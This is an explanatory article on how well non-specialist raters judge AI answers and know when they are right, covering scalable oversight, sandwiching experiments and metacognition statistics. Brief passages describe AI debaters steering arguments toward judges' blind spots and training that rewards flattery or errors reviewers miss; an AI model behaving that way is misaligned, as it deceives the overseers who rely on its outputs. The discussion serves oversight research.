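# Can non-expert overseers tell how well they judge AI work in specialist domains?

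## Why people judge AI work outside their own field

Companies that build AI language models pay people, usually called raters, to read and judge the models' answers. A rater may mark an answer as correct or incorrect, or pick the better of two. Many of these verdicts concern fields in which the rater never trained, such as medicine, law or physics. Raters may reach wrong verdicts, and they may also misjudge when their own verdicts deserve trust. Psychologists and statisticians were studying this second problem long before people began checking chatbots' answers.

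Developers use verdicts both to train AI systems and to measure them. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Training therefore pushes the language model toward whatever raters approve of, even when they are mistaken. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good, such as misleading information or flattery. To measure a system, developers can, for instance, count how many of its factual statements raters find accurate.

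Computers can check some work without human judgment, for example by running code to see whether it works or by verifying a formal mathematical proof. The Chinese technology writer 科技迷M (2026) points out in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that no such test exists for a financial analysis. AI companies are therefore paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as good work in their fields. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

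That is a large workforce, but it has to cover every subject people ask chatbots about, and its members can be expensive. On 4 December 2026, advertised pay for raters in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* (2026), which uses data from its publisher, the job board AITraining.jobs. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reported that raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies them to Google, earned $16 to $21 an hour.

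Generalists have taken on specialist material. In 2023, six of Google's contract workers told Bloomberg that they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without expertise in them (quoted in OSnews, *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans*). Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Raters at the contractor GlobalLogic could once skip prompts too far outside their knowledge, but Google reportedly withdrew that option in December 2024 (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" (Techzine, *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*).

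GlobalLogic does employ some specialists. A 2025 Guardian article, reprinted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a large body of generalist raters, a tier of "super raters" above them, and small pods of people with highly specialised knowledge within that tier. Google told the newspaper that the ratings are one of many signals it uses to measure its systems and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. All of this reporting rests on workers' accounts and leaked guidelines. It is decent evidence that people rate work outside their fields, but it doesn't show how often they get it wrong.

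Hiring more specialists would help for a while. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people most want AI's help where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, and they need that same judgment to tell whether the help is any good.

### What a specialist's verdict adds, and what it costs

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the central research questions of two machine-learning papers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works on tables of data could detect that the data had changed in character. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model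 credits and rented processors to produce a publishable paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The reviewers rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, with a stated reviewer confidence of 4 out of 5, and the data paper scored 1 out of 6, with a confidence of 5. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the data paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Anyone can follow this objection once someone has raised it, but raising it is easier for a person who knows how many other signals the agent could have tried.

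The agents had also collected reviews from AI tools, which raised many of the same faults as the specialists did. The specialists mainly added a sense of which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed those among many minor complaints, and the agents' own reviewer mostly returned "Weak Reject" where the specialists saw no case for acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its lenient reviews too much weight.

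The evidence is thin in places. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had their own preferred answers to the questions, and they were co-authors of the experiment. Nobody asked researchers from nearby fields to grade the same papers, so the study cannot tell us whether such people would have let them through. (One defect needed no expertise: both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit.)

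But grading in this depth takes days of a specialist's time per paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. Ordinary conference review takes less time and often assigns papers to reviewers who are not experts in the subject. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, in 2014 and in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Specialists, neighbouring experts and laypeople

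Here, a specialist is someone trained in the field being judged, a neighbouring expert is someone trained in a nearby field, and a layperson is someone trained in neither. The label depends on both the person and the question, so even within one afternoon of rating, a cardiologist is a specialist on heart failure, a neighbouring expert on kidney disease and a layperson on contract law.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, compare how a novice and a clinician evaluate an AI answer about a medical condition. The novice may attend to its tone or length. The clinician will ask whether the answer gets the urgency right, separates established protocols from contested ones, and sounds as sure as the evidence allows. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgment, so they have an interest in the gap between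 novices and experts being wide. Their comparison leaves out someone with some medical knowledge, who can look past the tone but may still not know what the clinician looks for.

A molecular biologist who rates AI answers on drug dosing, for example, can use much of their training. They know how a drug binds to its target and how enzymes break it down, so they would catch an answer that invents an enzyme. They can also convert units and read a dose-response curve, and they are used to checking claims against papers.

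The biologist also lacks what a pharmacist learns from daily practice. The biologist has never adjusted a dose for failing kidneys or for a patient who already takes six other medicines, does not know the normal dose ranges by heart, and has no intuition for which mistakes are harmless and which are fatal.

An expert in one field may be able to check only part of an AI answer that extends into another. Molecular biologists know methotrexate well because it blocks an enzyme that cells need to make DNA, and laboratories use it to select cells in culture. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take it in low doses once a week, and taking the same dose daily can be fatal. Suppose an AI answer explains the enzyme correctly and clearly, then recommends a daily tablet for arthritis. A molecular biologist can confirm that the explanation of the enzyme is right. Something other than knowledge of biochemistry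 determines whether the biologist then trusts the rest of the answer more or becomes suspicious of it.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably judge unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight". Most proposals use AI to help the human, for example by having one system criticise another's answer or having two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that such methods will still work when no human specialist can check the result.

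That hope is hard to test, because nobody can score a method on questions whose answers nobody knows. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed "sandwiching" as a way around this. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model using the method being tested. Cotra's examples include people who cannot code overseeing a model that writes code, and people who speak only one of two languages overseeing a model that translates between them.

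Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-specialists may use any tool except help from specialists or anything specialists have already written. Specialists grade the outcome only after the non-specialists are convinced that the model performs well. In an example that Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra, a group without clinical training tries to make a model give only sound medical advice and may not open a medical textbook. The participants aim both to do the task reliably and to build "justified confidence" that they are doing so.

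In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of specialists. Paid participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional exams. Participants scored 57% on their own, the model alone scored 66% with the best prompting, and participants who could chat with the model scored 75%.

The result encouraged people, but it needs two qualifications. First, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, recognising without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use. Second, the researchers excluded one of the five participants, who had scored 84% unaided despite not being recruited as a specialist. Training is only a rough guide to accuracy, and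 a layperson who is very good at trivia can distort an experiment's results.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly. Long cross-examination therefore does not seem to have produced the gain. They suggest that part of it may have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. This strategy requires people to recognise when they know the answer, but not to evaluate the model's arguments.

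### Being right, and knowing when

Raters can be right often and still be poor at telling when they are right. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, the participants' pooled vote on MMLU was comfortably more accurate than the model. But on the 84 questions where the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, only 81% of its answers were correct.

An example shows why it matters whether raters can tell which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong. Suppose two biologists each rate 100 dosing answers, and each gives 20 wrong verdicts. Each can escalate 25 answers, meaning pass them to a specialist, in this case a pharmacist who for simplicity never errs. The first biologist has a good sense of which verdicts are likely to be wrong, so the 25 include 18 of the 20 mistakes, and two remain. The second has no such sense and in effect chooses at random, so the 25 include about five mistakes,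 and about 15 remain. Both started at 80% accuracy and used the same amount of the pharmacist's time, but the first ends at 98% accuracy and the second at about 85%.

Jain and colleagues improved accuracy with this kind of routing, although they located the weak spots of a machine rater, not a human one. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and was right on 87.7%, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. They estimated the checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the checker was right on 60.5% and the humans on 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest, and the researchers chose the cut-off from among those that worked best on the same data, which inflates it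 a little. The humans still improved the result, despite being less accurate than the checker overall, because its level of agreement helped identify the sentences they would judge better.

The same study provides little evidence on whether humans can give that signal about themselves. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but they were told to try to avoid it, and the analysis counted it as a wrong answer.

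Errors in unknown places are much harder to handle. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, analyses this problem mathematically for debate between AI systems. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which. Errors in known places can "hopefully be dealt with by other means". For the rest, a low average error rate gives less protection than one would expect, because the average depends on which questions people get. A judge may be right on 99% of the questions that come up naturally, but that accuracy gives very little protection if the debaters' behaviour steers the argument toward the remaining 1%.

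Training can have a similar effect without anyone steering it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers optimise AI-generated research for human approval, the remaining mistakes are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue from incentives and do not measure the effect, but the dosing example illustrates the mechanism. The biologist marks down answers with faulty biochemistry but approves those with sound biochemistry and a fatal dosing schedule, so training makes the first kind rarer and the second more common. A biologist who feels sure of these verdicts will not refer any of them to the pharmacist.

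## How to measure whether raters know when they are right

Researchers measure whether raters know when they are right by asking them to state their confidence in each verdict and later checking the verdicts against the truth. Most measures of this ability come from psychology experiments in which people judged, for example, whether a grid held more X's or O's. The same calculations work equally well when people mark an AI system's answers as correct or incorrect.

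Suppose three raters judge the same 100 answers, choosing between two possible verdicts on each, and each rater gets 70 right. Rater A reports 70% confidence every time. Rater B reports 90% confidence on 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Rater C divides the verdicts into the same two groups but reports 100% confidence on the first and 80% on the second, where C is right no more often than a coin toss would be.

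| Rater | Confidence (verdicts right) | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (70 of 100) | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% (45 of 50), 50% (25 of 50) | 70% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 100% (45 of 50), 80% (25 of 50) | 90% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC2.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

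A calibration curve compares confidence with accuracy directly. The researcher groups the verdicts by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. A well-calibrated rater's points fall on the diagonal, where accuracy equals stated confidence. A's single point and B's two points fall on it. C's points lie below it, because C was right on 90% of the verdicts given with 100% confidence and 50% of those given with 80% confidence.

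Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m|$$

N is the number of verdicts and M is the number of confidence groups. Group m contains n_m verdicts, with accuracy acc_m and mean confidence conf_m. C's gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points for half the verdicts and 30 points for the other half, so C's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

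A's ECE is zero, yet A's confidence doesn't show which 30 verdicts are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, criticizes tests of language models for the same reason. A model that reports 90% on every question and gets 90% right has an almost perfect ECE, while a model can score worse even if users can use its confidence to pick out the answers to trust. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. A perfectly calibrated rater who reports 80% on ten verdicts usually won't get exactly eight right, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy.

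Both the curve and ECE require confidence expressed as a probability. In *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task*, Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald (2026) asked 100 students to name the emotion in recorded voices and to rate their confidence from 0 to 6. They divided the ratings by six to compare them with accuracy. For fearful voices, mean confidence was 0.34, while listeners were right 57% of the time. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a listener who circled 2 did not claim a one-in-three chance of being right, and the gap is not clear evidence of underconfidence.

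The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

Here f_i is the confidence in verdict i, and c_i is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a way to split it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} n_j (f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} n_j (\bar{c}_j - \bar{c})^2$$

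The index j runs over the confidence groups, c̄_j is the accuracy within a group, and c̄ is the overall accuracy. The first part depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three raters. The second is a squared calibration error, which is 0 for A and B and 0.05 for C. The third, called resolution, grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. It is 0 for A and 0.04 for B and C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.21 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.22 for C.

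Without the split, a Brier score is hard to interpret. A scores slightly better than C, although A's confidence, unlike C's, carries no information. A rater who always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, far better than B, despite being unable to pick out their own mistakes.

### AUROC2, and why C's problem is easier to fix than A's

Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to give right verdicts more confidence than wrong ones. To measure it, pair every right verdict with every wrong one and count how often the right one received more confidence, with ties counting half:

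$$\text{AUROC2} = P(f_{\text{right}} > f_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_{\text{right}} = f_{\text{wrong}})$$

B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right verdict received more confidence in 1,125 of them, the same in 850 and less in 125. Counting each tie as half, B scores (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.74, where 1 is perfect. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.50, the same as someone who picks confidences at random.

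The name stands for "area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve". Confidence above a chosen cut-off counts as high. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right verdicts given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence. With a cut-off between B's two confidence levels, the hit rate is 45/70 (64%) and the false-alarm rate is 5/30 (17%). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it equals the share of pairs computed above. Many older memory studies report a related measure called gamma, which leaves out ties and would be 0.80 for B. Fleming and Lau advise against gamma because a general tendency towards high or low confidence can distort it.

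AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidences, so B and C get the same score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the extreme case of a person who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. That person's AUROC2 is a perfect 1, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled.

A researcher with an answer key can correct C's confidence afterwards. The key shows that C is right 90% of the time after reporting 100%, and 50% of the time after reporting 80%. Replacing the stated numbers with the observed ones makes C's confidence match B's and lowers the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.17. C's confidence is 20 points too high on average, but subtracting 20 points from every report gives 80% and 60%, which still leaves an ECE of 0.10. The corrected numbers are estimates, since an accuracy of 50%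 measured over 50 verdicts has a standard error of about 7 points, and they hold only if C keeps using the scale in the same way.

A's confidence ratings can't be repaired in an equivalent way, because any rule that changes 70% to another number changes it for all 100 verdicts. The right and wrong verdicts stay tied, and AUROC2 stays at 0.50. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration when someone has to choose which verdicts to escalate.

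### d′, meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

AUROC2 is also flawed, because it rises with accuracy. When raters guess, they are right only by chance, so they can't tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones. A layperson may therefore score lower than a specialist simply because the layperson guesses more often.

Psychologists adjust for this with signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions made on noisy evidence. In this model each AI answer gives the rater some amount of internal evidence that the answer is correct. Correct answers produce more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The rater marks an answer "correct" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and researchers estimate it from the verdicts:

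$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of correct answers that the rater marks correct, F is the share of incorrect answers that the rater marks correct, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If half of the 100 answers are correct and a rater judges 70% of each kind rightly, then H is 0.7, F is 0.3 and d′ is about 1.05. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. If a rater becomes more lenient and marks more answers of both kinds as correct, percent correct can change, but d′ stays the same if the model holds. d′ does not measure confidence, so A, B and C could all have the same d′.

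An ideal self-monitor is a rater whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the verdict. If such a rater puts half of all verdicts in a high-confidence group and half in a low-confidence group, AUROC2 under the model would be about 0.56 at 60% accuracy and about 0.75 at 90% accuracy, even though the self-monitoring is perfect in both cases.

Meta-d′ comes from running the model backwards. For any given d′ and threshold, the theory fixes the curve of type 2 hits and false alarms that an ideal self-monitor would produce. The researcher looks for the d′ whose ideal curve best matches the confidences that the rater actually gave, and that value is meta-d′. Since it has the same units as d′, the two can go into a ratio:

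$$\text{metacognitive efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means that raters' confidence reflects all the evidence they used for their verdicts. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost when raters judge their confidence. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found a median ratio of about 0.8 among people in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments, who had each made at least 400 judgments with accuracy clearly above chance. Like AUROC2, the ratio doesn't show whether stated confidence is too high or too low.

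The worked example also shows that the ratio can exceed its supposed maximum. An ideal self-monitor with B's accuracy, who sorted half the verdicts into a high-confidence group, would be right on about 80% of those and 60% of the rest. B was right on 90% and 50%. If B treats correct and incorrect answers alike, B's meta-d′ is about 2.1 and the ratio is about 2, twice the supposed maximum. This excess comes from the model's assumption that all the answers are equally hard, not from exceptional insight on B's part. B's set apparently mixed easy answers with some on which B could only guess. Guggenmos warns that such mixtures inflate the estimates, because people can easily give high confidence to easy items and low confidence to hard ones.

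Noticing which answers are hard is useful when overseeing AI, so AUROC2 on a realistic mix of answers is arguably the better guide to how useful a rater's confidence will be. The ratio is suited to comparing how well two people monitor their own judgment, and both should then judge equally hard answers.

Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two options, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. It can't be used with a score from 1 to 6. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) cut the answer options in a set of reasoning puzzles from four to two so that they could use it. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ has no proper meaning for open-ended questions, and that using it on them anyway pushes the ratio toward 1 regardless of the confidence levels.

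Cacioli uses an alternative based on work by Dayan. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether a verdict is right that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

I stands for mutual information, and H here stands for entropy, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the confidence. This measure does not assume bell curves, but B and C both score 0.17, so it does not distinguish them either. A scores 0. Four small language models that Cacioli tested on trivia questions scored between 0.15 and 0.30.

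### The ratio near chance

The ratio becomes unreliable as accuracy approaches chance, because its denominator, d′, approaches zero. At 80% accuracy d′ is about 1.7, so an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ moves the ratio by about 0.12. At 55% accuracy d′ is about 0.25, and the same error moves the ratio by 0.8. The estimate of d′ is also noisy. A rater whose true accuracy is 55% can easily get 50 or 60 out of 100 right. At 50 the ratio is undefined, and at 60, with the same meta-d′, it is half what it should be.

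Guggenmos simulated two sessions of 250 judgments each for the same people. At 60% accuracy, their ratios in the two sessions correlated at only 0.2. At 80% accuracy and 400 to 600 judgments, the correlation was about 0.8. Real data also contain values that look impossible. In studies with fewer than 200 judgments per person, 4% of people had a negative ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

The usual advice is to aim for a d′ above 1, or roughly 69% accuracy (Rahnev, 2025, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*). Raters A, B and C, at 70%, would only just meet it. The advice is hard to follow when studying raters outside their field, who may be close to chance on the answers that matter.

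### How the measures perform on real data

Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large datasets from the Confidence Database. One test was whether the measures respond at all to how well people know when they are right. Rahnev lowered the confidence ratings on a few right answers and raised them on a few wrong ones, and all 17 scores fell, as they should.

The measures did much worse at separating self-monitoring from accuracy. Between the hardest and easiest versions of a task, AUROC2 rose by 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47. These effects are so large that it is unsafe to compare either measure between groups of different accuracy, which matters in the dispute over whether unskilled people lack insight. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of the dependence, and the ratio fell by just 0.18 standard deviations as the task got easier. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, as some researchers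 do, overcorrected, and the difference fell by 0.58 standard deviations. Guggenmos had also found a slight decline in the ratio at higher accuracy, but both studies drew on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Confidence bias also affects AUROC2 more than the theory implies. When Rahnev recoded people's answers to make them look more confident overall, AUROC2 rose by about half a standard deviation and the ratio by about a quarter.

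The stability of a person's score depends on how many judgments it is based on. Rahnev scored each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered judgments separately. With 100 judgments, the two scores correlated at 0.86 on average across the measures, but with 50 the correlation was only 0.42. Guggenmos had reported correlations of 0.6 or less for the ratio with fewer than 400 judgments. Rahnev thinks the results differ because many of the studies Guggenmos pooled mixed several conditions. If so, Guggenmos's lower figure may be closer to what ordinary rating work would produce, since that work also mixes conditions.

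Scores also change from day to day. Among 70 people tested on six days, the ratio had a test–retest reliability of 0.42 with 400 judgments a day and 0.23 with 100, while d′ had a reliability of 0.84 with 400. A company that chose its raters by this ratio after one afternoon of testing would be choosing largely on noise. AUROC2 and the other uncorrected measures were more reliable, but perhaps only because accuracy itself is stable.

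Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default, used with at least one other measure. Rahnev also recommends collecting at least 100 judgments per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. All six datasets involve perception, such as judging which way a pattern tilts. Rahnev expects the results to extend to memory and reasoning, but nobody has run the same tests on people checking dosing advice or legal arguments.

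### Confidence in one verdict and estimates of a whole score

The measures so far use a confidence rating for each verdict. Many studies instead ask a single question at the end, such as "How many did you get right?" or "What percentage of people did you beat?" The answers are global estimates, which measure something different from confidence in each verdict.

Suppose a researcher asks A and B at the end how many of their 100 verdicts were right. Both correctly answer 70, but only B has any idea which 70. McIntosh and colleagues point out that a global estimate can also be correct by luck. Fleming and Lau add that if the estimate is wrong, a researcher cannot tell from a single number whether the person has poor insight or just dislikes giving themselves a low mark. Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald describe an experiment by Kelly and Metcalfe on reading emotions in faces, in which confidence after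 each answer predicted accuracy but a general estimate made beforehand did not.

The word "overconfidence" covers several of these things at once. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide it into three:

- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. A student who believes they got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated their score.
- *Overplacement* is thinking you did better compared with others than you did. A student guesses that their score was the best in the class, when half the class beat it.
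- *Overprecision* is being too sure that you know the truth. Asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that, over many such questions, fewer than half contain the right answer.

Confidence in a single verdict mixes overestimation with overprecision. One classic question asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure they answered correctly is both overestimating their performance and too certain of a fact, and no analysis of that one number can separate the two. C's extra 20 points are ambiguous in the same way. Moore and Healy therefore recommend asking people to estimate their score on a whole set of questions. C might well report 100% and 80% confidence on individual verdicts and still say at the end that about 70 were right.

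People can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their own score on hard tasks while believing that they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. So a finding that raters were overconfident means little unless we know what the researchers asked.

### Every measure needs true answers

Each formula above requires knowing whether the rater's verdict was right. This is easy to check on a trivia quiz. In a specialist field, someone more reliable than the rater has to establish the truth for the 100 or 400 answers needed for a stable score. If each answer is a research paper that takes days to grade, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, grading 100 of them would take one specialist most of a year.

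Errors in the key also distort the scores. Suppose the key is wrong on a random 10% of B's verdicts. B's 90% group then appears to be right only 82% of the time, while the 50% group still appears to be right half the time. AUROC2 drops from 0.74 to 0.68, and B wrongly appears overconfident.

Cacioli found that grading errors had distorted a measurement of how informative AI models' confidence was. The program that graded the models' trivia answers against a list of accepted ones often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human gradings showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In earlier versions of the paper, ranking the four models by how informative their confidence seemed gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. After Cacioli corrected the grading, this pattern weakened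 on one set of questions and vanished on the other, and the model that had ranked first for informative confidence dropped to third. Those questions had short factual answers that anyone could look up. An answer key for medical or legal advice depends on specialists' judgment, and if the specialists tend to miss the same errors as the rater, the rater's confidence will look better founded than it is.

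## The Dunning–Kruger pattern and how much of it is a statistical artifact

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. The usual explanation is that noticing mistakes takes the same knowledge as avoiding them. If this is right, people who rate AI answers outside their own field will have trouble noticing their own rating mistakes. Researchers have reproduced the pattern many times but have argued about its cause since 2002. Much of the pattern appears even in simulated data where everyone has equal insight into their own ability.

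### Four tests at Cornell

The effect is named after Kruger and Dunning (1999), who in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* tested undergraduates and then asked them how well they had done compared with other students. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The quarter of students who agreed least ranked at the 12th percentile on average, meaning they did better than about 12% of the group, but they put their own ability at the 58th percentile.

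Three more studies used logic questions from a law-school admission guide, grammar questions, and puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The table gives the average rank on each test and the rank students thought they had achieved.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual rank, estimate | Top quarter: actual rank, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 45 | 12, 62 | 86, 68 |
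| Grammar | 84 | 10, 61 | 89, 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13, 53 | 90, 79 |

The weakest students still rated themselves lower than the strongest students did. Many websites illustrate the effect with a curve that shows beginners as the most confident of all, at a peak called "Mount Stupid". McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, point out that this curve doesn't come from real data.

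Kruger and Dunning explained their results by a "dual burden", arguing that the skills that make people competent "are often the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes faulty sentences and, for the same reason, can't see what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning did not apply this to every skill, since a bad golfer can still see that a shot has gone wrong. They also held that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can overrate themselves in it. Few people, for example, think they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

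Two follow-up experiments tested the explanation. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters graded five other students' tests. The top quarter's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After seeing how others had done, the top scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom scorers did not lower theirs. Grading someone else's answers is close to what AI raters do, so this is useful evidence that people with weak knowledge judge answers less accurately. It doesn't show whether they knew which of their grades to trust.

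In the other experiment, students tried ten card puzzles. Half then spent about ten minutes learning how such puzzles work, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their own answers and marked the ones they believed were right. Students in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 puzzles on average. The trained students in this group lowered their estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, whereas the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Kruger and Dunning considered this the best test of their theory, since bad luck on a test can't explain why people change their minds after a lesson.

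The lesson clearly taught these students that their answers had been wrong, but it is less clear that it improved their self-monitoring. The researchers measured "metacognitive skill" by counting how many of the ten answers a student correctly classified as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students scored 9.3 and untrained students 3.5. But a student who got every answer wrong can score a perfect 10 by marking them all wrong, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For students with almost no correct answers, the count is almost the same as ten minus the overestimate, so it can't do much to explain the overestimate.

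### How the pattern arises without any difference in insight

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to go with less extreme scores on another that is imperfectly related to it. McIntosh and Della Sala use height and weight as an example. Among 100 people, the 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect relation between height and weight is enough to explain this. Test scores and self-estimates are also imperfectly related, so people at the bottom of one ranking will on average rank higher in the other.

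One reason for the imperfect relation is luck. Suppose 1,000 people each have an even chance of getting any question right on a 100-question test, and all of them know this and predict a score of 50. Luck will spread out their scores. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 44 and seem to have overestimated themselves by six points, while the top quarter will seem to have underestimated themselves by six, even though everyone's self-knowledge was perfect. On a second test, both groups would average about 50, as they predicted. The illusion comes from using the same score both to sort people into groups and to calculate their errors, which critics call "double-dipping". Using separate tests removes it.

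Separate tests don't help with the other reason, which is that people have only a vague idea of how they did. Suppose a test measures everyone's true percentile rank without error, but people's self-estimates are unrelated to their scores. The true ranks of the bottom quarter average 12.5 and those of the top quarter average 87.5. If self-estimates average 65 in every group, the bottom quarter overestimates by 52.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by 22.5. The next table also shows the results for average self-estimates of 50 and 35.

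| Quarter | True mean rank | Error if estimates average 65 | Error if they average 50 | Error if they average 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +52.5 | +37.5 | +22.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | +27.5 | +12.5 | −2.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | +2.5 | −12.5 | −27.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | −22.5 | −37.5 | −52.5 |

The column for 65 looks much like the Cornell results. On the logic test, students in the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by 50 points, and those in the top quarter underestimated themselves by 18. The correlations between students' scores and their various self-estimates were at most 0.19.

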